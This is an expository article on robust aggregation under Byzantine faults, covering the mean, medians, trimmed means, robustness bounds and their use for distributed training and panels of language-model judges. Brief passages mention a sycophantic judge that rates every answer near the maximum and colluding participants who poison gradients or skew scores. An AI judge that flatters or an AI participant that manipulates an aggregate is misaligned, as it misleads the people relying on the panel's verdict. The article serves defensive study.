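# Robust aggregation of correlated model-generated reports under Byzantine faults

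## Combining reports when some of them may be arbitrary

Robust aggregation is the task of combining several reports into one result when some of them may be arbitrarily wrong. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s as a problem of contaminated data, while computer scientists came to it by studying groups of machines that have to keep working when a few of them are faulty. In both fields, each of n participants (computers, sensors or AI models, for example) submits a report, which may be a number, a vector (a list of numbers) or a verdict. A rule called the aggregator turns the n reports into one output. Up to f of the reports may be faulty, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. A single arbitrary report can move the mean, the obvious aggregator, to any value, so much of the field consists of alternatives to it.

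Developers have recently begun using panels of language models to grade answers, choose between responses and approve actions. These models often share training data and methods, and they tend to make the same mistakes. The reports that agree may therefore all be wrong, which is a different problem from having a few bad reports among many good ones.

### What "Byzantine" means

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several divisions of an army camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals communicate by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors.

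Each general i observes the enemy and sends the others a value v(i), and each then combines v(1), ..., v(n) into a plan. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, but traitors may do anything. Lamport and colleagues wanted all loyal generals to reach the same plan, and they wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. Most of their paper concerns the first aim, which is hard because a traitor can send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another. The second aim requires a robust way to combine the values, which is the problem robust aggregation addresses. If one trusted aggregator receives each report once, there are no conflicting copies to reconcile, and the aggregator only has to combine the reports.

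In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume that the central server is reliable and that only the machines reporting to it may fail. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) drops this assumption and copies the server onto several machines, some of which may also be faulty.

A Byzantine report may take any value, and its sender may choose that value after seeing everything else. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the faulty machines know the whole system, including the aggregator and the vectors that the other machines propose, and can work together. The 2019 paper adds unlimited computing power and a covert network between them. These powers matter because a single extreme value is often easy to spot. When machines collude, some can send extreme values that shift the apparent centre of the reports, while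 another sends a value that looks moderate beside them. If a machine sends nothing, the server in the 2017 model acts as if it had received a vector of zeros.

This model is useful even when no participant is malicious. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and uneven distribution of data among machines as practical causes of faults. Another cause is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without raising an error signal. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had pulled from service for this defect. Most of the disturbances to the gradients were small, but they could lead training to different final weights and sometimes caused spikes in the training loss. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training program treats the wrong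 value as valid and uses it in the parameter updates. It also cites an estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that such events could affect training every week or two at Gemini's scale.

A guarantee that holds against an informed, colluding adversary also holds against all of these accidents, so the designer does not need to predict them. However, when every error is moderate and centred on the truth, the mean is the best rule available, and a more cautious aggregator is slightly less accurate.

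### Four kinds of report

The largest body of theory concerns gradients. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps to lower a measure of error, and the gradient is the vector that indicates how that error responds to a change in each parameter. In distributed training, each machine computes a gradient from its own sample of the data, and a server combines the gradients and updates the model. The machines may have different owners. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) with unvetted participants who could join or leave over the internet at will. Each participant ran 30 training steps locally and uploaded a compressed record of how its parameters had changed. A validator scored the submissions and selected the contributors for each round. The system then rescaled the contributions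 relative to their median length, so that no oversized one could dominate, and averaged them.

The second kind of report is a score. A language-model judge reads a question and an answer and rates the answer on several attributes, so its report is a short vector. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) catalogues the ways such a judge fails, most of them mundane. A judge may produce malformed output, which the parser turns into a row of zeros. Averaged over thirteen judges, this happened in 0.6 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 per cent on another, but the smallest judge failed this way on 33 per cent of the multilingual prompts. Another judge may rate every response near the maximum.

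A vote is a choice among fixed options, such as the generals' "attack" or "retreat", or the label that each of nine models assigns to a pair of sentences in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In other systems, votes trigger an action. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, consider models that inspect a proposed change to a computer system and endorse or reject it. The change goes ahead once enough models endorse it. Unlike a faulty number, a faulty vote cannot be arbitrarily far from the others, but it can still reverse the outcome when the honest votes are nearly balanced.

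The last kind is the plain numerical estimate, such as a time, a distance, or a probability. Lamport and colleagues, who had radar stations and clocks in mind, noted that two processors reading the same clock while it advances may get different times even though nothing is broken. They proposed taking the median (the middle value in order) to keep the result within the range that the clock supplied. Honest reports therefore normally differ, so an aggregator cannot simply throw out whatever disagrees.

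### A panel of seven models

A small invented example makes the setting concrete. Seven language models score the same answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Six of them are honest and report

4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5.

The seventh report is Byzantine, so n = 7 and f = 1. It might be 0 because the model's output was malformed, or 10 because the model is sycophantic. It might be 10,000 if no one checks that scores are within the scale. Or an adversary who has seen the other six reports might choose 4.2, a plausible score from a slightly strict judge.

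The mean of the six honest reports, the honest mean, is 5.07, and their standard deviation is about 0.27. The aggregator receives seven unlabelled reports, so it cannot simply exclude the faulty one and average the rest. It needs a rule that gets close to 5.07 whichever report is faulty.

### Honest reports can be wrong

In this report, an honest participant is one that follows its instructions. It reads the question, applies the scoring guide it was given and submits the result, which may still be mistaken. The definition comes from the loyal general in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982), who does what the algorithm prescribes. In the systems of that time, the difference between following instructions and being correct hardly mattered, because processors that run the same program on the same input produce the same output. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" states that majority voting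 relies on this. If the input device is faulty, the paper's method can only ensure that all processors use the same meaningless value, so its remedy is to install several input devices.

Language models can follow a voting protocol correctly and still approve a wrong decision. He and Yu describe an operator who asks to give a software account write access to a live system. Several models examine the request. Each identifies itself correctly, receives the same evidence, follows the voting procedure and answers on time, and together they approve a change that breaks a rule separating two parts of the system. None of the models is Byzantine, but they may have the same weights or ancestry, similar training data, or the same prompts, search results or tools, and any of these can lead them to the same wrong conclusion.

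A wrong report can be treated as Byzantine, since a Byzantine report may take any value at all. Acharya and colleagues treat the flattering judge this way, though it may be doing its best to follow instructions. But every guarantee in this field depends on the faulty reports being few, and none holds when they are the majority. If six of seven models misread the answer in the same way, relabelling them as Byzantine gives f = 6, and no aggregator can offer a guarantee. He and Yu also note that counting mistaken participants as Byzantine is a safe simplification, but it erases the difference between mistakes that pile up on one wrong answer and mistakes that scatter. So it is better to keep "honest" for participants that follow instructions, and to describe their mistakes separately.

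### Shared error and own error

An honest report has three parts:

report = truth + shared error + own error.

The truth is the value that a report is meant to estimate. For a judge's score, the truth has to be the score that some reference procedure, such as careful rating by experts, would assign. The shared error is the part of the mistake that several honest reports have in common. The own error is the rest of the mistake, and it is independent of the other reports.

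Suppose the answer in the example deserves 5.0 and the models have no shared error. Their own errors are then −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Now suppose the answer deserves only 4.0 because it contains an invented reference, which all six models missed, and that this oversight raised every score by one point. The models' own errors are the same as before, and so are the six reports, so someone has to check the reference to tell the two cases apart. Averaging the reports doesn't help, because it partly cancels the models' own errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

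Some judges on a panel can share an error that the others do not make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives the example of ten judges who vote eight to two for a response. Three of the eight have the same blind spot, so the eight votes provide less evidence than eight independent votes would.

Two errors are independent if learning one of them gives no information about the other. Two pupils who studied separately may each get a date wrong in an examination, but one pupil's slip is no guide to the other's. If both learned from a textbook with a misprint, the first pupil's wrong answer makes the same wrong answer from the second much more likely. Correlation puts a number on one common form of this dependence. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two errors rise and fall together over many questions. Independent errors have correlation 0, and errors that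 move in exact step have correlation 1. (A correlation of 0 does not quite prove independence, since errors can be linked in subtler ways.)

The split into shared and own error gives the correlation directly. Let the shared error vary from question to question with variance S, and let each model's own error have variance E and be independent of the shared part. The correlation between the errors of any two models is then

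S / (S + E).

With S = 1 and E = 0.25, it is 0.8, so the two models share most of their error. For votes, the calculation uses 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one.

Correlation should be computed between the models' errors rather than their scores, because two accurate judges give similar scores even if their errors are unrelated. Even then, correlation misses any constant error the models share, because it measures variation around each model's average error. If every model scores every answer exactly one point too high, the correlation is unaffected, but a comparison with trusted scores would reveal the error.

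How reasonable it is to assume independence depends on where the reports come from. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent and correct on average, and they achieve this by having each machine draw its data at random and separately from the rest. This makes the shared error zero by construction. Acharya and colleagues start from the same assumption for judges, treating an honest score as the truth plus the judge's own noise. They acknowledge that real panels violate this assumption, since language models are not drawn at random from an independent population. The violations are large enough that all nine of Kohli's models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, when we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent.

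### Two distances

Whether the output of an aggregator deserves belief comes down to two questions. Is the output close to the honest reports? And are the honest reports close to the truth? For a numerical report the two distances add up to a limit on the total error:

distance from output to truth ≤ distance from output to honest mean + distance from honest mean to truth.

If an aggregator returns 5.1 for the panel of seven, it misses the honest mean by only 0.03, which is excellent whatever the seventh report was. The total error is 0.1 if the correct score is 5.0, and 1.1 if it is 4.0. In the second case, almost all of the error comes from the distance between the honest mean and the correct score, which the aggregator cannot control.

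The theory of Byzantine faults addresses the first distance. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) judge an aggregator by how far its output can fall from the average of the honest reports, relative to how much those reports vary. This definition does not include the true value. The omission does little harm in gradient training with randomly drawn data, because the honest mean approaches the true gradient as more machines take part. With a panel of language models, however, it can hide errors that the honest models share. Bareilles and colleagues observe that when all the honest reports coincide, any reasonable rule should output their common value. If six honest models all report 5.0 for an answer worth 4.0, a rule that returns 5.0 therefore meets the theory's standard.

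## Why one arbitrary report defeats the mean

The mean gives every report a fixed weight whatever its value, which allows a single participant to decide the result. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every aggregator that multiplies each report by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Let V₁, ..., Vₙ be the reports, either numbers or vectors, and let none of the weights w₁, ..., wₙ be zero:

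output = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + ... + wₙVₙ.

Their lemma states that one Byzantine participant can make this output equal any value U. To prove it, suppose that the last participant is the faulty one and that it submits

Vₙ = (U − w₁V₁ − ... − wₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / wₙ.

The aggregator multiplies this report by wₙ and adds the other terms. The honest reports cancel, and U is left.

In the panel of seven, each weight is 1/7 and the six honest scores add up to 30.4. An attacker can raise the mean to 9 by reporting 32.6, which brings the total to 63, even though no honest model gave the answer more than 5.5.

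The same arithmetic works for gradients. In each round of training, the server multiplies the combined gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the model's parameters. If six honest gradients average g, a seventh report of −13g turns the mean into −g, and the server takes a full step in the wrong direction. An attacker who knows the step size and the current parameters can choose its report so that a single update sets the parameters to any values it likes.

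### More participants and unequal weights

A larger panel looks safer because each report counts for less, but the attacker can make up for this by sending a larger value. If the honest reports average h, the value it needs is

h + n(U − h).

The false report's distance from the honest mean therefore has to grow only in proportion to n. With 700 judges and the same honest mean as before, a report of about 2,758 produces a mean of 9, and sending that number is no harder than sending 32.6.

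A larger panel is also more likely to contain a faulty report. If each model fails independently on 1 per cent of questions, a panel of seven has at least one failure on about 7 per cent of them, and a panel of 100 on about 63 per cent. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of reports whose replacement can move the output arbitrarily far. For the mean of n reports it is 1/n, so it falls as the panel grows. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives 1/(N + 1), because it counts a bad observation added to N good ones, and notes that no estimator can have a lower breakdown point.

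Splitting a fixed amount of training data among more machines leaves each machine with less data, which makes its honest report noisier. This is a problem for robust rules too. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), the extra error from Byzantine reports depends on their fraction and on the amount of data per machine, so adding machines this way can make robustness harder to achieve.

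Unequal weights fail for the same reason as equal ones. Suppose the operator distrusts the seventh model and gives it half the weight of each of the others. That model can still force a 9 by reporting 56.2 instead of 32.6. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server would first have to find out which participant is faulty. The lemma also covers weights based on past accuracy if the operator fixes them before the reports arrive. An aggregator falls outside the lemma only if the way it combines the reports depends on the reports themselves, as in the Covenant-72B training system, which rescales contributions relative to their median length.

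### What the attacker has to know

To hit a chosen value exactly, the attacker needs only the weights and the weighted sum of the other reports, not the individual reports. A rough guess at the sum is often nearly as good. If the attacker on the panel believes that the others average 5.5, it sends 30 and gets a mean of 8.63 instead of the 9 it wanted.

Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't need it. When all machines draw their training data from the same distribution, an attacker who controls a representative share of them can estimate the mean and spread of everyone's reports from those machines alone. With a panel of publicly available language models, an attacker might estimate these by running the same models on the same question.

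A sender can disrupt the mean without seeing any other score. A score of 10,000, for example, raises the panel's mean to about 1,433. An accident such as a misplaced decimal point or a corrupted memory cell can do the same damage.

### Bounded scales and clipping

The lemma assumes that the aggregator accepts any value, but a judge's score has a known range that the panel can enforce. The panel could reject scores outside 0 to 10, or clip them to the nearest end of the scale. The seventh model could then set the mean no lower than 4.34 (by reporting 0) and no higher than 5.77 (by reporting 10), so it could not produce a mean of 9.

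With f faulty reports among n,

output − honest mean = (f/n) × (mean of the faulty reports − honest mean).

On a scale of length K, the difference in brackets cannot exceed K, so the shift is at most fK/n. For the panel, this limit is 1.43 points. The actual shift is at most about 0.7 points because the honest mean lies near the middle of the scale.

Adding judges helps as long as the number of faulty ones stays the same. One faulty judge among 100 can shift the mean by at most 0.1. But if a tenth of the judges are faulty, they can shift it by up to one point at any panel size, while the random error of the honest mean keeps shrinking as the panel grows. Even a small shift can change a decision. If the pass mark is 5.5, a single report of 10 passes an answer that the six honest models would have failed.

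A judge that returns zeros or rates everything near the maximum can bias the mean only by a limited amount, because its scores stay on the scale from 0 to K that Acharya and colleagues define. They nonetheless write that averaging a panel of judges incurs "unbounded bias" whenever a single judge fails in one of the ways typical of language models, and their proof lets the corrupted score lie arbitrarily far from the truth. They also describe parsers that emit values outside the scale, and the claim holds for those until someone adds a range check.

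Gradients have no natural maximum length, so the server has to set one. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes norm-bounding, in which the server shortens any vector longer than a threshold T to length T, keeping its direction, and then averages the vectors. With this limit, f faulty vectors out of n can move the average by at most 2T × f/n.

Choosing T is difficult. *RoFL* (2021) tests thresholds set at multiples of the median length. At 1.5 times the median, none of the three attacks it compares succeeded. Attacks on a few chosen inputs had considerable success at about 15 times the median, and attacks on the model's overall accuracy began to work at about 30 times. A threshold that was too tight interfered with training because it also shortened honest gradients. Using the median matters because one enormous vector would raise a threshold based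 on the mean length.

### When the mean is the best choice

Suppose that every report is honest and that the errors are independent, average zero and have variance E. The variance of their sum is nE. Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the variance of the mean is

E/n.

A panel four times as large therefore has half the typical error. If the errors also follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), no unbiased rule has a smaller variance than the mean. Acharya and colleagues state the condition more loosely, as errors that are centred on the truth and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare. This is a good guide but not an exact one, because when errors are spread evenly over an interval, the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports is more accurate than the mean.

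Robust rules protect against faulty reports but use the data less efficiently. In large samples, the variance of the median is 1/(4np²), where p is the probability density of the reports at their centre. For normal errors this is (π/2) × E/n, about 57 per cent more than the variance of the mean. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) expresses the same result as an efficiency of 63.7 per cent, so the median of 1,000 reports is about as accurate as the mean of 637. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates that when a group of AI monitors combine their reports to detect trouble, switching from the mean to the median increases the expected detection delay by the same factor of π/2.

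The median can be more precise than the mean when errors have heavy tails. If errors follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median has half the variance of the mean in large samples. The Cauchy distribution has even heavier tails, and under it the average of a thousand reports is exactly as scattered as a single report.

The mean has a different advantage when the honest reports are skewed, because the median of a skewed distribution generally differs from its mean. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and more data does not close this gap. The paper also describes training a classifier on handwritten digits, where half the examples were one digit, a quarter another, and so on. With the median and similar rules, the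 classifier learned only the two most common digits, even though no machine was Byzantine. The honest gradients for the rare digits were ignored because they lay far from the rest.

Robust rules differ widely in how much accuracy they lose. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare several on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, with 1,000 participants holding different kinds of data. Plain averaging reached 86.6 per cent accuracy. Averaging after removing the extremes in each coordinate matched it, the coordinate-wise median reached 84.2 per cent, and Krum, which keeps only one participant's vector, reached 46.9 per cent.

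The mean can even be the better choice when some participants are faulty, if their reports cannot be far wrong. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that compute their gradients correctly from mislabelled data. In one experiment, ten machines learned to recognise handwritten digits, and one had its labels reversed, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. The mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules when the data were divided at random, but it was the most accurate when each machine held examples of a single digit. In the second case, every rule was still less accurate than training without an attack.

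Their theory explains the reversal. The mean's residual error grows with δ²A², where δ is the fraction of poisoned machines and A is the greatest distance between a poisoned gradient and the overall honest gradient. For robust rules, the error depends instead on how far apart the honest gradients are. If that distance is about A, no rule that treats the machines alike can beat the mean by more than a constant factor.

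Shejwalkar and colleagues make a practical case for averaging in federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model without sharing their data. Much of the research assumes that an attacker controls up to a quarter of the participants, or 250 million devices for an app with a billion installations. With 0.1 per cent of participants training on poisoned data, plain averaging still reached 85.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10. With 0.01 per cent sending manipulated updates, it reached 82.9 per cent, but on a handwriting task the same fraction cut accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent.

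These results are consistent with the lemma. The server selects only some of the participants in each round, so when attackers are such a small fraction of participants, many rounds may include none. If a round does include an attacker and the server does not limit its report, the attacker can still choose the output.

### Small shifts that add up

A panel that scores a single answer makes its error once, but in training each round starts from the parameters the previous round produced, so errors accumulate and an attacker can gain from a shift too small to notice in any one round. Random errors partly cancel because they point in different directions, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the total from a constant shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the random error in each round is about 1 and the shift is 0.1, the two totals are equal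 after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the random errors add up to about 100 and the shifts to 1,000.

The honest gradients oppose the drift more strongly as the parameters move away from the best values, so the drift eventually stops. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ, a constant shift s in the combined gradient moves the resting point by s/μ and raises the loss there by s²/(2μ), so the same shift does more damage when the curvature is smaller.

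Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for any method that does not track which machine sent which report in earlier rounds. Given enough machines, there are problems on which the error stays at least of the order of δσ²/μ however long training lasts, where δ is the Byzantine fraction and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. The limit applies to the mean and to the usual robust rules. Clipping does not remove it, since the attacker's reports can stay within the normal spread of the honest ones.

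Baruch and colleagues showed experimentally that an attacker controlling 20 per cent of the machines could halve the accuracy of a CIFAR10 model with small but consistent changes. Karimireddy and colleagues respond by having each machine send a running average of its recent gradients (momentum). Averaging shrinks the honest machines' random errors but not a constant shift, so the shift is easier to detect.

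## How many faulty reports can be tolerated, and the medians that reach the limit

An aggregator can resist a faulty report by taking into account where that report lies among the others. The median and several related rules do this, and some of them can tolerate almost half of the reports being faulty, which is the most any rule can tolerate.

### Why half is too many

Suppose six models score an answer and up to three of them may be faulty. Three models report 4 and the other three report 9. Either group could be the honest one, so the correct output could be 4 or 9. The aggregator receives the same six numbers in both cases, so it returns the same output, which misses the mean of the honest reports by at least 2.5 points in one case. Choosing the output at random does not help, because the average error is still at least 2.5 points in one case.

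An attacker can place its group as far from the honest group as it likes, so the error has no limit. (On a scale from 0 to 10, a panel that always answers 5 is never wrong by more than five points, but nobody needs a panel for that.) The same argument works when more than half of the reports are faulty. Any useful guarantee therefore requires

n > 2f.

A panel of seven can tolerate at most three faulty reports, and so can a panel of eight.

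The argument assumes that the aggregator knows only the reports. Acharya and colleagues note that when corrupted judges form a majority, no rule can identify the truth without further information about how they fail. For example, if the operator of the six models knew that faulty models only err by scoring too high, the group that reported 4 would have to be the honest one.

The median reaches this limit. On a panel of seven, its breakdown point is 4/7, because replacing three reports cannot move the output arbitrarily far but replacing four can. Krum, which selects a single report, needs a slightly larger honest majority, n > 2f + 2.

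### Agreement without a trusted aggregator

Many accounts of Byzantine faults give a stricter limit, n > 3f. It comes from *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which considers processors that have no central server and can only send messages to one another in pairs. Each processor holds a private value, and the honest processors must all arrive at the same list of values, with the correct value for every honest processor. According to a later summary on the paper's web page, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The paper proved that they cannot, and that tolerating f faults takes at least 3f + 1 processors.

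To see why three are too few, let A send a value to B and C, who then tell each other what they received.

- In one case, A is honest and sends "attack" to both, but C is faulty and tells B that it received "retreat". B must settle on "attack", because it has to adopt the value of an honest sender.
- In another case, A is faulty and sends "attack" to B and "retreat" to C. C honestly tells B that it received "retreat".

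B receives the same messages in both cases, so it settles on "attack" in both. When A is faulty, C hears "retreat" from A and "attack" from B, so by the same reasoning it settles on "retreat". B and C are both honest in this case, but they disagree. Further rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty participant can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones. The argument extends to any n ≤ 3f if A, B and C each stand for a group of at most f participants.

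Signatures change this because nobody can forge A's signature. If A is honest, C has no signed "retreat" to show, and B can ignore its claim. If A is faulty, B and C can show each other the conflicting orders that A signed, and both can fall back on a default agreed in advance. With signatures, 2f + 1 participants are enough, the same number that a trusted aggregator needs, because signatures stop participants from misquoting one another but not from submitting false values of their own.

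A combined value can stay close to the honest reports only if n > 2f. If participants exchange unsigned reports, n > 3f is needed for the honest ones to be sure of holding the same values to combine. A panel of ten models can therefore tolerate four faulty models if they all send their scores to one reliable program, but only three if they exchange unsigned scores and each acts on its own result.

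### The robustness coefficient

A rule that survives f faulty reports may still be inaccurate. To measure how inaccurate, Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient of an aggregator F as the largest possible value of

‖F(x₁, ..., xₙ) − m(S)‖² / V(S).

Here x₁, ..., xₙ are the reports, S is any set of n − f of them, m(S) is the average of the reports in S, and V(S) is their variance (their average squared distance from m(S)). The maximum is over all possible reports and all choices of S, because any n − f of the reports may be the honest ones.

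Suppose the seventh report in the panel of seven is 10 and the output is 5.1. If the other six reports are honest, the output is 0.03 from the honest mean and the ratio is about 0.015. But the 10 might be honest and the 4.7 faulty, in which case the honest mean is 5.95, the honest variance is 3.33, and the ratio is about 0.22. A rule's coefficient is at least the largest ratio in any such example.

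The definition refines one from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), under which a rule is robust with constant κ if the ratio never exceeds κ. A rule that meets this condition with κ = 2 also meets it with κ = 3, so Bareilles and colleagues assign each rule a single coefficient, the smallest κ that satisfies the condition.

No rule has a coefficient below

f / (n − 2f).

The proof by Allouah and colleagues again uses two situations that the aggregator cannot tell apart. Let n − f reports equal 0 and the other f equal 1. If the reports equal to 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero, and a rule with a finite coefficient must return 0. But the honest reports may instead be the f reports equal to 1 and n − 2f of those equal to 0. Their mean is then f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is f²/(n − f)²,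 which is f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

For ten reports, the lower bound is 0.125 with one faulty report, 0.33 with two, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. Its square root is a distance, so no rule can guarantee an error smaller than 0.35 standard deviations of the honest reports with one faulty report, or 1.41 with four.

In training, the coefficient κ limits how good the final model can be. Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the average honest gradient at the end of training, which would ideally be zero. The bound is 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. G² limits how much the honest machines' gradients differ because their data differ. Longer training shrinks only the second term. If all honest machines have identical gradients, G is zero, and any rule with a finite coefficient eventually brings the honest gradient to zero.

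### The median and the trimmed mean

To find the median of the panel's scores when the faulty model reports 10, put them in order:

4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.5, 10.

The middle one is 5.1. With an even number of reports, the usual convention is to average the two in the middle.

The trimmed mean also uses the ordered list, but it drops the f lowest and f highest reports and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1 it drops 4.7 and 10, and the other five scores average 5.14. The mean of all seven scores is 5.77, and the mean of the six honest ones is 5.07. If the seventh model reported 10,000 instead of 10, the median would still be 5.1 and the trimmed mean would still be 5.14. Whatever that model reports, the median stays between 5.0 and 5.1 and the trimmed mean between 4.98 and 5.14.

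When reports are vectors, the coordinate-wise versions apply these steps to each coordinate separately, so the output may combine coordinates from different reports.

A median stays within the range of the honest reports whenever fewer than half of the reports are faulty (n > 2f). If it lay above every honest report, at least half of all the reports would too, and those would all be faulty, so f would be at least n/2. The same reasoning rules out a median below the honest range. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) argues similarly for the trimmed mean that a faulty value above every honest one must be among the f highest, so trimming removes it. Any faulty values that remain therefore lie within the honest range.

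When the number of faulty reports is close to the limit, an attacker can still move the median a long way within the range of honest scores. If only four of the panel's seven models are honest, reporting 4.7, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1, and the three faulty ones report 10, the median is 5.1, the highest honest score. If the honest scores were widely spread, the median could be far from their mean.

Acharya and colleagues use the name "trimmed mean" for a different rule, which discards the reports farthest from the ordinary mean. Two colluding models can defeat this rule on a panel of seven. Suppose the five honest models report 5 and the two faulty ones report 105 and 605. The mean of all seven is 105, which is exactly what one of the faulty models reported. The rule therefore keeps that report and discards 605 and one of the honest reports, leaving five reports that average 25. Trimming the two highest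 and two lowest reports instead would remove both faulty ones and return 5.

#### How close they come to the best possible coefficient

When faulty reports are rare, the trimmed mean can be much closer to the honest mean than the median is. Suppose 50 honest reports equal −1, 50 equal 1, and one faulty report equals 1. The honest mean is 0, but the median is 1, a full honest standard deviation away. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is 1/99, or about 0.01. Allouah and colleagues use an example like this to prove that the median's coefficient is at least 1/3 however small the faulty fraction is, while the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks with that fraction. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) restates the proof that the trimmed mean is within a constant factor of the lower bound, provided the faulty fraction is bounded away from one half.

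Allouah and colleagues also offer a remedy for the median, which they call nearest neighbour mixing. Before taking the median, the server replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports nearest to it, including itself. In the example, each report of 1 becomes 0.02 and each report of −1 becomes 0, so the median drops from 1 to 0.02.

The table gives the proven limits for ten reports without mixing, as multiples of the honest standard deviation. The last column also applies to the geometric median, which the next subsection explains.

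| Faulty reports | Best any rule can guarantee | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise and geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The table gives upper limits on the error, and the true worst cases may be milder. For the ordinary median, a short calculation gives a smaller limit. At least half of the reports lie at or above the median, so at least n/2 − f honest ones do. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how far above the honest mean that many honest reports can lie. This limits the coefficient to n/(n − 2f), so the median is at most 1.12 honest standard deviations from the honest mean with one faulty report in ten, and at most 2.24 with four in ten. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the rules. Bareilles and colleagues make a similar point about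 Krum, whose published limits they tightened. They list the exact coefficients of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as an open problem.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each report as a point in space. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to the reports:

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + ... + ‖z − xₙ‖.

For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If the formula used squared distances, the answer would be the mean, because squaring makes a report's pull grow with its distance. With plain distances, every report pulls equally hard at any distance, so a minority of faulty reports cannot move the output arbitrarily far.

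Allouah and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let D be the distance from the honest mean to the geometric median. Moving from the one to the other brings the output closer to each faulty report by at most D, which saves at most fD in total. An honest report at distance r from the honest mean is at least D − r from the geometric median, so its distance grows by at least D − 2r. Since the geometric median has the smallest total distance, the growth cannot exceed the saving. With R for the sum of the honest distances r,

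(n − f)D − 2R ≤ fD, and therefore D ≤ 2R / (n − 2f).

With seven reports, one of them faulty, D is at most 2.4 times the average honest distance. This upper bound grows without limit as n − 2f approaches zero.

Acharya and colleagues use a different bound, due to Minsker. If all but a fraction α of the reports lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of that point. The bound is 1.01r when α is 0.1, 1.11r when it is 0.3 and 1.74r when it is 0.45. The point may be the truth or a wrong value on which the honest reports agree.

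#### Computing it

No general formula gives the geometric median in two or more dimensions. The usual method is an iteration that Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start from the mean of the reports.
2. Give each report a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point.
3. Move to the weighted average of the reports.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point hardly moves.

If the current point coincides with a report, the distance between them is zero and the report's weight would be infinite. Acharya and colleagues therefore use a modified version that keeps the distance in step 2 at or above a small positive number.

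They give the example of an answer scored from 0 to 5 on two attributes, with a true score of (2.5, 2.5). A faulty judge reports (0, 5). Both numbers are within the scale, but the point is 3.54 away from the true score. Suppose three honest judges report (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4). The iteration starts at the mean of the four reports, (1.88, 3.13), where the faulty judge has a quarter of the weight. The first step cuts that share to 10 per cent and moves the point to (2.25, 2.75). The second cuts it to 3.5 per cent and moves the point to (2.40, 2.60). The points approach (2.45, 2.55), very near the honest mean of (2.5, 2.5).

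For a handful of judges, this takes microseconds. But stopping the computation early can be risky. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) show in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that the error of an approximate geometric median can grow with the length of the longest vector, so a huge faulty report regains some influence. They recommend first discarding vectors longer than a set threshold.

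#### Joint distance and separate axes

The coordinate-wise median, which examines one attribute at a time, is also (2.45, 2.55) for the same four reports, because 0 and 5 are extreme values on their axes and the median does not depend on how extreme they are. The report of (0, 5) therefore does not show that the geometric median is better than the coordinate-wise median, as Acharya and colleagues use it to argue.

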